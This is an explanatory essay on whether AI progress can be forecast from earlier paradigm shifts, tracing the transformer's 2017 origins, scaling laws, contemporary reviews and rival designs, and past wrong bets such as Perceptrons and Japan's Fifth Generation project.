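# Whether the pace of AI progress can be predicted from the history of earlier AI paradigm shifts

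## What counts as a paradigm shift, and what would it mean to predict the pace?

People in artificial intelligence (AI) often call a change in the field's main technique a paradigm shift. Here the term means a change in the technique that most AI research and investment builds on. Researchers have changed their main technique several times since the field began in the 1950s. For decades most of them wrote rules by hand. Later they let programs learn from data, and since 2017 they have come to build most leading systems on one design, the transformer.

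Governments, companies and researchers want to know how fast AI will improve, and past paradigm shifts are an obvious place to look for evidence. But few people foresaw how important the transformer would become, which gives forecasters some reason to distrust any forecast that extends past the next shift. How much they should distrust it depends on what exactly they are trying to predict.

### The techniques in plain words

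A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes a result to the next layer. To set the weights, a computer trains the network on millions or billions of examples. For each one, it runs the network, measures how wrong the output is, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. Whatever the network learns about cats or French grammar is stored in the weights rather than written by a programmer.

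Text is hard for such a network because the meaning of a word can depend on another word far away. Before 2017 the usual solution was the recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. The LSTM (long short-term memory), a variant with controls over what the summary keeps and drops, dominated language work. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), Google's public announcement of the new design, illustrates the weakness of recurrence with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network can determine what "bank" means only after processing every word between "bank" and "river", and decisions that need more such steps are harder to learn. Reading in sequence also makes poor use of modern chips, which work best when they do many calculations at once.

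Attention removes the need to process a sentence one word at a time. To interpret "bank", the network compares it with every other word in the sentence and gives each a score. It then takes an average over all the words, weighted by these scores, so "river" can count heavily and "arrived" hardly at all. Researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks; the transformer used attention without the recurrence. Uszkoreit reported that the transformer translated English into German and French better than recurrent networks did, and trained up to ten times faster.

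The last piece of vocabulary is the scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to experiments and that relates a model's error to the computing power, data and parameters (the number of weights) behind it. The simplest kind looks only at data:

ε(m) ≈ α · m^β

Here ε is the error on examples the model has not seen, m is the amount of training data, and α and β are constants that researchers must measure for each kind of task. Because β is negative, the error falls as the data grows. With β = −0.1, every tenfold increase in data cuts the error by about a fifth. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reported curves of this shape in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, once the training set was large enough for a model to do better than guessing. It also reported that better architectures could lower α but did not change β. This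 is important for forecasting because it means that a new design started from a lower error but then improved at the same rate as the old one.

### The usual list, and why lists differ

Most histories of AI contain some version of this sequence.

| Date | Technique | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | Perceptron | A single layer of artificial neurons learns to sort inputs into classes |
| 1960s to 1980s | Symbolic AI and expert systems | Programmers write human expertise into the machine as if-then rules |
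| 1986 | Backpropagation | An efficient way to work out how each weight contributes to the error makes networks of several layers trainable |
| 2012 | Deep learning | AlexNet, a network of many layers, wins an image recognition contest |
| 2017 | Transformer | Attention replaces recurrence |
| 2020 | Large-scale pretraining | GPT-3, over 100 times the size of its predecessor, takes on new tasks from a few lines of instruction |
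| 2022 | Training on human feedback | People's judgements of good and bad answers turn text predictors into usable chatbots |
| 2024 | Reasoning models | Models learn to work through intermediate steps before they answer |

Progress between the rows was uneven. *A Brief History of AI*, an Oregon State University course page, describes two "AI winters", periods of low funding and interest. The first lasted from 1974 to 1980, and the second from the late 1980s to the early or mid-1990s.

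Other writers would draw up this table differently. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, a 2025 essay, has four entries: 2012, 2017, 2022 and 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog, has six, beginning with neural networks in the 1950s. It leaves out expert systems because it covers only the work that led to today's large language models (LLMs, the networks behind chatbots). *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* has four eras, none of them specific to the transformer: expert systems, machine learning, deep learning, and a "general intelligence" era of broadly pretrained models.

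Working researchers do not agree on what counts as a paradigm shift either. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Many of them used "paradigm shift" for changes of method that come every few years. Several counted prompting, or steering a model with written instructions, as one, though most thought current work on it was a distraction from something more fundamental. Anna Rogers, a computer scientist in Copenhagen, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that, speaking as a linguist, she would not call LLMs a paradigm shift. She said the principle of learning from a mass of text in the hope that this helps with another task goes back to the word embeddings of 2013.

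These disagreements affect any estimate of when the next shift is due, even before anyone makes assumptions about the future. Averaging the gaps in the Freethink list gives a shift every four years, while the four eras, which run from the mid-1960s to the early 2020s, give one roughly every nineteen.

The list is also compiled in hindsight. Most AI research in 1986 was symbolic, so backpropagation did not change what most researchers built on for many years. It is on the list because neural networks eventually became dominant. The list omits dead ends, so a forecaster cannot use it to estimate how often promising techniques fail. Its newest entries, human feedback and reasoning training, changed how developers train transformers but did not replace transformers. Whether they count as paradigm shifts depends on how much of the existing technique a shift must replace.

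### What the word owes to Kuhn

The term "paradigm shift" comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, "paradigm" has a narrow sense, an exemplary piece of science that a community takes as its model, and a broad one, all the theories, instruments and values that the community shares. In "normal science", researchers solve puzzles within the paradigm and mostly ignore or explain away results that do not fit. When too many of these results accumulate, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis. A revolution follows if a rival paradigm takes over, though the new paradigm may not explain everything the old one did. Kuhn also held that science before and after a revolution is "incommensurable", meaning that there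 is no common measure for assessing the two.

Kuhn was writing about the natural sciences, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whereas AI is largely engineering. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* borrows his word "paradigm" "in a generic sense", to mean the theories and methods a community accepts as its guide. Part of Kuhn's pattern still applies to AI. Expert systems stalled because extracting knowledge from experts and writing it down as rules could take years or decades. Classical machine learning then stalled because people had to decide by hand which features of the raw data the program should use. Each bottleneck pushed researchers towards the next method, much as anomalies do in Kuhn's account. The shift to deep networks also brought a loss, because they perceive far better than their predecessors but are much harder to explain.

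The transformer fits Kuhn's scheme less well. Recurrent networks had known weaknesses in 2017, but the leading approaches to language still relied on them, and nobody needed a crisis to justify trying something else. More importantly, researchers could compare old and new designs on the same tests. Google ran the transformer on standard translation benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed way of scoring, and compared its results with those of earlier networks. If successive AI techniques were incommensurable in Kuhn's sense, nobody could measure the pace of progress across a paradigm shift, even in retrospect.

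Such lines do stop mattering, though. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that the hallmark of a paradigm shift is that questions researchers used to think important "now no longer get asked". His example is sentiment classification, judging whether a sentence expresses positive or negative emotion, which was once central and is now peripheral. An accurate 2015 forecast of scores on that task could still have missed most of what happened.

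### Three questions that get mixed up

Predicting AI progress can mean predicting which technique will win, when the next paradigm shift will come (whatever it turns out to be), or how fast capability will grow. The third prediction makes sense only with a stated measure of capability, such as a benchmark score or the length of task a system can finish. The pace of progress is the yearly rise in that measure.

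A technique forecast predicts which method will prove decisive, while a trend forecast extends a measured series into the future without specifying which methods will continue it.

A forecaster can be wrong about which technique will dominate and still predict the trend in performance well. Suppose that in early 2017 she expects recurrent networks to dominate language work for another decade. She also fits a scaling law with β = −0.1 to an error rate of 10 percent, and predicts that a hundred times more data will reduce the error to about 6.3 percent. The transformer then replaces recurrent networks. Suppose it lowers α, the law's multiplier, by a tenth and leaves β unchanged. With a hundred times the data, the error is 5.7 percent, about 0.6 percentage points below her forecast, even though she was wrong about the technique.

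Researchers have also made the reverse mistake of adopting the right technique but misjudging the pace of progress. After Google's BERT model showed in 2018 what transformers could do, many language researchers began using them. Sam Bowman, then a professor at New York University, recalled to Quanta Magazine that the background assumption was that transformers would not get much better than BERT "without new breakthroughs". That assumption proved wrong in 2020 with the arrival of GPT-3, a much larger transformer.

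### Two rival theses

One argument is that the pace of AI can't be predicted because its decisive steps were unforeseen. The surprise is well documented. Quanta interviewed 19 current and former language researchers, and several recalled that they or their colleagues had been unimpressed by the transformer in 2017. Christopher Callison-Burch, of the University of Pennsylvania, remembered trying his recent doctoral students' dissertation topics on GPT-3 and realising that he could probably redo in a month what had taken a student five years. He said of ChatGPT, which was released two years after GPT-3, "I didn't predict it. I don't think anyone did."

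Another argument is that the pace is unpredictable in principle. Anyone who could describe a future technique well enough to know what it will achieve would already be most of the way to inventing it, so if the pace depends on such inventions, nobody can know it in advance. This argument is especially strong for people who think the present technique will run out. Astral Codex Ten cites Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two well-known critics of LLMs, as holding that the field took a wrong turn with language models. LeCun thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that can do most valuable work at least as well as people) may come from some other kind of deep learning, and Marcus expects it to come from combining deep learning with something else. On either view, the progress curves of today's models don't lead to AGI, and its arrival date depends on a discovery that hasn't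 been made yet.

The rival thesis accepts that paradigm shifts are surprising but denies that this makes the pace of progress unpredictable, just as an insurer can set a sensible premium without knowing which houses will burn down. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that past paradigm shifts let scaling continue once the old technique had stopped turning extra resources into results efficiently. On this view, laboratories don't need a replacement for LLMs while scaling still improves them. If it stops doing so, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try out the proposals they already have, after which progress resumes from where it left off at about the same rate. The best forecast would then be an extrapolation of current scaling, even if LLMs themselves never reach AGI.

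According to the Freethink essay, the particular technique might matter so little because the ideas behind all four breakthroughs were old, and each breakthrough drew on a new source of data: labelled images, the text of the web, human judgements, and automatic checkers such as calculators and compilers. The essay suggests that without the transformer, researchers might have settled for LSTMs or found something else to learn from the web. Its evidence is a single case, in which a team spent about a year adjusting a different architecture until it roughly matched a BERT-like transformer trained on the same data. This shows that a substitute can exist once people know what to aim for, but not that they would have found one by 2018 or that it would have scaled as efficiently. The essay's account also makes it harder to extrapolate from past trends, because the next shift would depend on a new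 source of data, perhaps video or robots, and scaling laws don't predict when one will become available.

The trend thesis has two other weaknesses. AI has had eight shifts on a generous count, too few to average over the way an insurer averages over thousands of houses. Scaling laws also describe prediction error, while forecasters usually care about what a system can do. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* says the laws give reason to expect continued improvement in LLMs *if* success at predicting text is a good proxy for general intelligence.

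Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take a position between the two theses in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They find that trends in computing power and the regularity of scaling laws have predictive value. They also find that too few forecasts have passed their date with a known outcome to show how well calibrated the field's methods are, and that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

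Both camps can accept that nobody reliably names the winning technique in advance. They disagree about whether a new technique changes the rate of progress or only sustains it. Any long data series on AI progress already covers past shifts, including unexpected ones. Anyone who extrapolates from it therefore assumes either that the current technique will last or that its successors will arrive about as regularly as earlier ones did.

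## What people could foresee about the transformer in 2017

The transformer is the usual example of a paradigm shift that took the field by surprise. Much of the evidence for that surprise comes from people's memories, including interviews that Quanta Magazine published in 2025, eight years after the transformer was introduced. Papers, peer reviews and announcements from 2014 to 2018 are a better guide to what people knew, because ChatGPT's later success could not have influenced the people who wrote them.

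### Attention before the transformer

In 2014 researchers had only recently begun to translate with pairs of recurrent networks. The first network, the encoder, read the source sentence and compressed it into a list of numbers. The second, the decoder, wrote the translation from that list, one word at a time. The list had the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was a bottleneck. They had the encoder keep a separate list of numbers, or vector, for every source word, and gave the decoder a fresh mixture of those vectors each time it wrote a word:

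cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

Here hⱼ is the vector for the j-th source word and cᵢ is the mixture for the i-th word of the translation. The weights αᵢⱼ are positive and add up to one. A small network, trained with the rest of the system, sets them by scoring how well each source word fits the point the translation has reached.

Adding attention to a recurrent network raised its English-to-French translation score from 17.82 to 26.75 BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a machine's translation overlaps with a human one. The gain was largest on long sentences. One test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The network without attention went wrong halfway through and ended with the French for "according to his state of health".

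Still, the scores gave readers in 2014 little reason to favour attention. Moses, a conventional system that worked with tables of phrases, got 33.30 on the same test. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), which came out the same month, reported 34.8 for LSTMs without attention, and no difficulty with long sentences. The set-ups differed, so the scores don't show which idea was better. Bahdanau has since called attention "a nearly obvious idea that was waiting for GPUs to be fast enough", as quoted in *Pandemonium*, a history of the transformer. GPUs are the chips used to train neural networks. He may be right that someone would have found attention soon anyway, but that doesn't mean people in 2014 could tell how far it would go.

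Two years later a team at Google tried attention without recurrence. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) describes a network for a small task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If Bob can't sleep because of the thunder, then "Bob is awake" follows, and a program can work this out by matching "can't sleep" with "awake" without representing the meaning of the whole sentence. The network did this kind of matching with 382,000 parameters and got 86.3 percent of the answers right, the same score as an earlier LSTM-based network with 3.4 million parameters. Accuracy rose to 86.8 percent when the words within each sentence could also influence one another.

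One of the four researchers was Jakob Uszkoreit, who later proposed the same step for translation. But the 2016 result was only weak evidence that the step would work there. The basic network ignored word order, which a translation system must take into account, and the team limited its conclusion to "at least for this task".

### How the transformer works

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built a translation system with no recurrence at all. Their network computes three vectors for each word: a query, a key and a value. It gets them by multiplying the word's current representation by three matrices of learned weights. To update a word, it compares that word's query with the key of every word in the sentence, and then uses the results as weights in an average of the values. In one line:

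Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per word. QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key (the matching entries multiplied together, then added up), so a high number means a good match. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Long vectors tend to give large dot products, which would push nearly all the weight onto one word and leave the network with almost no signal to learn from. The formula therefore divides the scores by √dₖ before applying softmax, where dₖ is the number of entries in each key.

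In a hypothetical example, the network is updating the word "bank" in "the river bank". Queries and keys each contain four numbers, so √dₖ is 2. Each value has two entries, one for water and one for money.

| Word | Dot product with the query of "bank" | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value (water, money) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| bank | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0.5, 0.5) |

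The weighted sum of the values is (0.79, 0.12). The vector for "bank" was evenly split between water and money at first, and after one round of attention it mostly represents water. The numbers are invented, and the entries in a real network's vectors seldom have such clear meanings.

The network adds this result to the old representation of "bank" and passes the sum through a small ordinary network. The 2017 design did this in six successive layers in the encoder and six in the decoder. Each layer had eight sets of queries, keys and values, so that different sets could pick up different relations between words. Using one set instead of eight lowered the translation score by 0.9 BLEU. A weighted sum is the same whatever order the words are in, so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each word's representation to mark its position.

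Without recurrence, the calculation for "bank" doesn't depend on the result for "river" in the same layer, so a chip can process all the words at once. The decoder can also work in parallel during training. Because the correct translation is already known, the network can train on predicting all of its words simultaneously, provided that each prediction uses only the words before it. To ensure this, Vaswani and colleagues set the scores of later words to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. When translating a new sentence, the trained system still writes one word at a time.

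Attention compares every word with every other, which takes computation in proportion to n²·d, where n is the number of words and d the length of their vectors. A recurrent layer needs n·d². With vectors of 512 numbers and a sentence of 50 words, that is about 1.3 million operations for attention against 13 million for the recurrent layer. With a text of 5,000 words, attention needs ten times more computation than the recurrent layer. Vaswani and colleagues suggested comparing each word only with nearby words in very long texts, but left this for later work. In 2017, this arithmetic supported doubts that the design would ever handle a book.

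### The results in 2017

The BLEU scores differ between versions of the paper. Vaswani and colleagues report 27.5 for English to German and 41.1 for English to French in the abstract on the conference's proceedings site, but 28.4 and 41.0 in the full paper in the same proceedings. The abstract of a later revision has 28.4 and 41.8, although the body of that revision still has 41.0 for French. The table below follows the full paper in the proceedings. An ensemble is a group of networks whose predictions the researchers combine.

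| System | English to German (BLEU) | English to French (BLEU) | Operations to train, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Facebook's convolutional system | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Ensemble of Facebook's systems | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base size | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.0 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

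The base transformer trained in 12 hours on one machine with eight NVIDIA P100 chips, and the big one took three and a half days. In English-to-German translation, the base model beat Google's recurrent system by 2.7 BLEU points with a seventh of the training computation. In English-to-French, the base model scored below both Google's system and Facebook's convolutional one, while the big model beat every earlier single network but fell just short of the best ensemble.

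The team also tried the design, with hardly any adjustment, on parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. It scored 92.7 with extra data, against 93.3 for the best specialised parser. This was the paper's only evidence that the design might be good for more than translation.

### The reviews

NIPS (2017), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, published three reviews of it, all favourable. The first reviewer found the approach strikingly different, called the paper "a clear accept" and described it as "already the talk of the community", with many people trying to reproduce the results. This reviewer had spent a lot of time rebuilding the system and expected improvements of this kind to affect language processing "almost instantly". But the reviewer also wrote that "none of the underlying techniques here are strikingly novel in themselves", and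 saw the achievement as combining them and getting the details right.

The second reviewer praised "an entirely novel architecture" but wanted formal definitions, tests of statistical significance, and evidence that the network did better on long sentences. The third reviewer found the paper clear and hoped for a longer version. The second reviewer's estimate of the improvement over earlier work, about 1 BLEU, fits the proceedings abstract better than the final paper, so the reviewers were probably judging weaker results than the ones people read today.

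The published reviews of the transformer paper show no sign of the near-rejection described in a popular story, although they carry no numerical scores. *Deep Learning*, a web essay, claims that reviewers at some venues rated the paper "marginally below acceptance threshold", and concludes that paradigm shifts are hard to recognise as they happen. TechSpot says the team published "quietly". Newspapers did pay the paper little attention, but people who built translation systems noticed it.

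No reviewer raised the possibility of a much larger network, or of training one on ordinary text instead of translated sentences. They read the paper as work on translation with a useful secondary result in parsing, which was reasonable given its contents. The first reviewer did predict a wide impact, but only because so many people already used this type of system. Three good reviews of one famous paper also can't show that reviewers recognize important work in advance, since other papers may have had equally warm reviews and then had little influence.

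### The rivals

In May 2017, a month before Vaswani and colleagues published the transformer paper, a team at Facebook published another system designed to avoid step-by-step reading. Gehring, Auli and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*, used convolution, the technique behind most image recognition at the time. Each layer combines a word with its near neighbours, and stacking layers extends the range, so six layers with a window of five words cover 25 words. As in the transformer, training can run in parallel across the whole sentence. The system beat Google's LSTM translator by 0.5 BLEU on German and 1.6 on French, and produced translations about ten times faster.

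ByteNet, another convolutional design, came out in 2016. In both convolutional systems, the number of steps needed to connect two words grows with the distance between them, whereas the transformer connects any two words in one step. That was a good theoretical reason to prefer the transformer once it existed. Before June 2017, a well-read forecaster could have predicted that a more parallel design would replace recurrent networks in translation, but she would probably have expected that design to be convolutional.

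Even after the transformer appeared, the evidence was mixed. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) noted that a new design usually arrives with a "bag of tricks" for training it, and that it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the tricks. So they added the tricks to an LSTM system: several sets of attention weights instead of one, a rescaling step that keeps training stable, a method that discourages overconfident predictions, and a better way of coordinating many chips. The improved LSTM system scored 28.49 on German, against 27.94 for the big transformer in the same test, and 41.00 against 40.73 on French. Hybrids of the two designs scored higher still. The team worked at Google and included two of the transformer's eight inventors, Llion Jones and Niki Parmar.

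The recurrent model still took more computing time to train. The LSTM system processed 30 examples per second on each chip, and the big transformer processed 50. Chen and colleagues trained the LSTM system for German in 40 hours on 32 chips, while the transformer took 48 hours on 16. The LSTM system therefore used two-thirds more chip time and scored half a point higher on BLEU. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) says the improved LSTM system traded computing efficiency for performance.

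For someone who only wanted good translations in April 2018, this was a reasonable trade-off. It became a bad one for anyone who planned to train networks hundreds of times larger, but there was no obvious reason to do that for translation. The largest training set in these experiments had about 36 million sentence pairs, each of which needed a human translation. People who still believed in recurrent networks that spring had a new result from Google to support them, so it would be unfair to say they had missed the obvious.

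### What the inventors expected

The transformer's inventors said in 2017 that they wanted a general-purpose design. At the end of their paper, Vaswani and colleagues wrote that they planned to use attention for "input and output modalities other than text", and named images, audio and video. That August, Uszkoreit wrote that the team had already started on images and video, and invited readers to train their own transformers with software Google had released.

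Their later recollections go further. Vaswani told Dawson (2023), in *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT*, that he had been "seeking a universal model" that would combine all kinds of input. In NVIDIA's account of a 2024 panel discussion, Aidan Gomez recalls that the ambition to handle every type of data was there "on day zero". The paper's closing paragraphs mention images and sound, which partly supports these recollections, but wanting a universal model does not mean they expected to get one.

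Other memories from the same panel make the work sound less planned. Jones recalled that the team removed parts of the network, expecting it to do worse, and were surprised when it improved. This gave the paper its title. Noam Shazeer compared recurrent networks with steam engines and said the industrial revolution would have been possible with steam alone, but more of "a pain". He also told the Financial Times, in an article that Today in the Markets reposted, that he joined the project because he thought it would make life "much, much better for all AI researchers". If he remembers his reasons correctly, he was hoping for a better tool, which is much less than predicting a chatbot.

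DevPulse's *The Paper That Broke Google's Brain* claims that nobody, "including the authors", realised they had designed the basis of ChatGPT. Probably nobody did foresee the product itself, and Dawson writes that a system like ChatGPT wasn't necessarily Vaswani's goal. But the claim understates the inventors' foresight, because they published their wider ambitions within months.

Few people seem to have expected the transformer to last, either. Kevin Knight, who had led Vaswani's research group at the University of Southern California, told Dawson in 2023 that with new leading methods appearing every few months, "you'd expect transformers to be replaced by now".

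### From the paper to GPT and BERT

OpenAI announced its first GPT model on 11 June 2018, a year after the transformer paper. *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018) describes it as "a combination of two existing ideas: transformers and unsupervised pre-training". In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next word in a large body of ordinary text. Developers then adjust it for a particular task with a much smaller set of labelled examples. According to Longterm Wiki, the model beat models designed for a single task on 9 of 12 language benchmarks.

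The transformer's speed had seemed only a convenience while training depended on a limited supply of translated text. Pre-training removed that limit by using ordinary text, which is far more plentiful. The transformer's ability to process more text per chip therefore became more useful, and OpenAI hoped for further work on "larger and more diverse datasets".

Google, which had invented the transformer, released BERT in October 2018, only four months after OpenAI released GPT. GPT used the decoder half of the transformer, while BERT used the encoder half and learned by filling in hidden words. Many language researchers preferred BERT. Unlike Google, OpenAI kept making the same kind of network larger.

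The field recognized the transformer's importance in less than two years. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing*, a 2017 survey, describes it as a faster form of attention with positive results "on tasks ranging from translation to parsing". *Transformer Networks for State of the Art Natural Language Processing*, a blog post from March 2019, calls it "perhaps the most groundbreaking result" in deep learning in 2017. The blogger had put off studying the transformer until a course assigned homework on it.

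### The part nobody could read off the paper

In the 2017 paper, Vaswani and colleagues trained versions of the transformer with between 28 million and 213 million parameters and concluded that bigger models were better, though the gains were modest. A six-layer model with 65 million parameters scored 25.8 BLEU on their development set, the sentences they used for tuning. The 213-million-parameter model scored 26.4, but adding two layers to the smaller model lowered its score to 25.5. GPT-3, three years later, had 175 billion parameters, roughly a thousand times as many as the 165 million in the proceedings abstract. Small and uneven gains on a translation score, across a less than eightfold range of sizes, were no indication that a network as large as GPT-3 would pick up new tasks from a few lines of instruction.

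At least one of the transformer's inventors was already thinking about scale. In January 2017 Shazeer and others published *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, but their design put its extra capacity between recurrent layers. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, published late that year, gave a reason to expect error to keep falling as data grew. Neither paper made it possible to predict what a system with much lower error could do.

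Hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more predictable once it has happened, distorts this history in two ways. It makes the inventors' remarks about other modalities seem prophetic, though Facebook's team would seem just as far-sighted if convolution had won. It also makes the doubters look foolish, and retellings exaggerate how much they missed, as in the story that the paper was nearly rejected, which the reviews don't support.

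The surprise was more about scale than about the technique. People in the field saw within months that the transformer was very good at translation, and a forecaster who read the paper in the summer of 2017 could have predicted with fair confidence that it would spread through language processing. But no one had measured how well it would work at a thousand times the size, and no one could deduce this from the design, so laboratories had to pay for larger networks to find out.

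## Past bets on which technique would win

The first readers of the transformer paper had only a few months of evidence, but other researchers have had decades to judge a technique. Some recorded their judgement in books, national programmes and signed wagers, and the outcomes of most of these older bets are now known. The researchers who bet wrong were usually well informed and often relied on correct facts.

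### Neural networks, 1969 to 2012

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that the single-layer networks of the time could not compute some simple functions. The smallest example is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A perceptron switches on when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs (0 or 1), w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and t is a threshold. It has to stay off when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative. It has to switch on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, and the perceptron wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

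A network with another layer does not have this limitation. One unit can detect that at least one input is on, another can detect that both are, and an output unit can subtract the second result from the first. Minsky and Papert knew this, but they bet that adding layers would lead nowhere. They had no proof, only what they called "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". In a new edition in 1988, after backpropagation had made such networks trainable, they objected that the results came from toy problems and that no theory showed they would hold up at a realistic size. They were right that there was no such theory, but large networks later worked without one.

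In March 1995, Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik of Bell Labs made two bets against each other about neural networks, each for a dinner, with Yann LeCun as witness. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand, with clear conditions and bounds, why big neural networks trained on large databases work, and he lost. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody in his right mind would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995, and he lost too.

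Vapnik had good reason for his view. He had helped invent the support vector machine, a rival method with a much better theory behind it, and for years it was the sensible choice. *AI Research Trends (Annotated)*, a chapter from AI100's 2016 Stanford survey of the field, describes it as the usual method for most visual classification "until just a few years ago". Someone who backed support vector machines in 1995 would have been right for about fifteen years and wrong afterwards, so a forecast of which technique will win can't be scored unless it gives a date.

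LeCun drew a different lesson in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, a reply to Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy. He argued that in the history of technology, working inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. If so, forecasters who favour the best-understood technique will tend to miss the next one that works.

### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

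In the early 1980s, logic seemed the technique most likely to win. The approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics or probability, according to a history column in Communications of the ACM. Some had begun to make money. By 1986 the computer maker DEC was saving an estimated $40 million a year with XCON, an expert system that worked out which parts a customer's order needed.

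Japan's trade ministry started its ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982. The planners thought of intelligence largely as drawing conclusions from stored facts and rules, so they set out to build computers for that purpose, with many processors working in parallel on programs written in logic. They aimed for up to a billion inferences per second. The engineers built working parallel machines, but when the project ended in 1992, the New York Times reported that it had cost more than $400 million and missed many of its goals. Ordinary workstations had become so fast that few companies wanted special hardware. Faster inference also didn't make it easier to turn experts' knowledge into rules, which was the real bottleneck.

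That same year the ministry began another ten-year project, Real World Computing. It included neural networks, the family of techniques that eventually won, but it ended about a decade before AlexNet.

### What the field planned to work on, 2016 to 2019

Research agendas are a fairer test than the opinions of a few famous people because they show what a whole community found promising. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The first panel, which had 17 members, wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). Its chapter on research trends lists eleven "hot" areas: large-scale machine learning, deep learning, reinforcement learning, robotics, computer vision, natural language processing, collaborative systems, crowdsourcing, algorithmic game theory, the internet of things, and neuromorphic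 computing (chips modelled on the brain).

Neither attention nor language models appear in that list, although Bahdanau and colleagues had published their work on attention two years before. The list does include large-scale learning, deep learning and reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results), which became main ingredients of today's chatbots. But the panel gave them no priority over the internet of things, and explained that the list only showed which areas were popular. The panel was half right about hardware. It suggested that a larger wave might come once neural networks ran on dedicated neuromorphic chips. Companies did build dedicated chips, but they were conventional digital ones that multiply large tables of numbers quickly.

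The panel's bigger error was about generality. It wrote that each application "typically requires years of specialized research", and that AI does not deliver life-changing products "as a bolt from the blue". Four years later, GPT-3 could take on many tasks without specialised research. Constantin (2026) reported in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, chair of the 2026 panel, said "powerful general purpose AI tools" had become an everyday reality since 2021.

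American researchers made a more deliberate bet in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019), which drew on three workshops with 91 researchers from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial organisations. Its priorities were "integrated intelligence" (combining separately built abilities and creating shared stores of machine-readable knowledge), "meaningful interaction" between people and machines, and "self-aware learning" (which included learning from small amounts of data and from instruction). Neither attention nor large language models appear in the executive summary. The workshops ran from November 2018 to January 2019, just after Google had released BERT.

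Some of the abilities Gil and Selman hoped for, such as learning from a few examples, arrived with GPT-3 in 2020, but by a different method, making a language model larger. They had expected fundamental progress to come largely from universities, because industry concentrated on practical, near-term problems. They also wrote that AI would still be "far from having general intelligent capabilities" in twenty years, a prediction for 2039 that is still open. The roadmap also requested federal money, which gave them a reason to stress problems that needed long academic programmes.

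### Skill or selection?

A few people did back the right technique early. Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio worked on neural networks when most of the field preferred other methods. Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, built ImageNet, a database of millions of labelled images, while most of her colleagues worked on better algorithms. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* calls her dataset essential for showing what neural networks could do on GPUs.

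If enough researchers bet on which technique will win, somebody will be right by luck. Suppose 100 researchers each back one of 20 techniques at random. On average, five of them pick the winner, and the chance that at least one does is over 99 percent. A single success is therefore weak evidence of foresight. Two in a row are stronger evidence, since each researcher has a 1 in 400 chance of that by luck, and the chance that anyone in the group manages it is about 22 percent.

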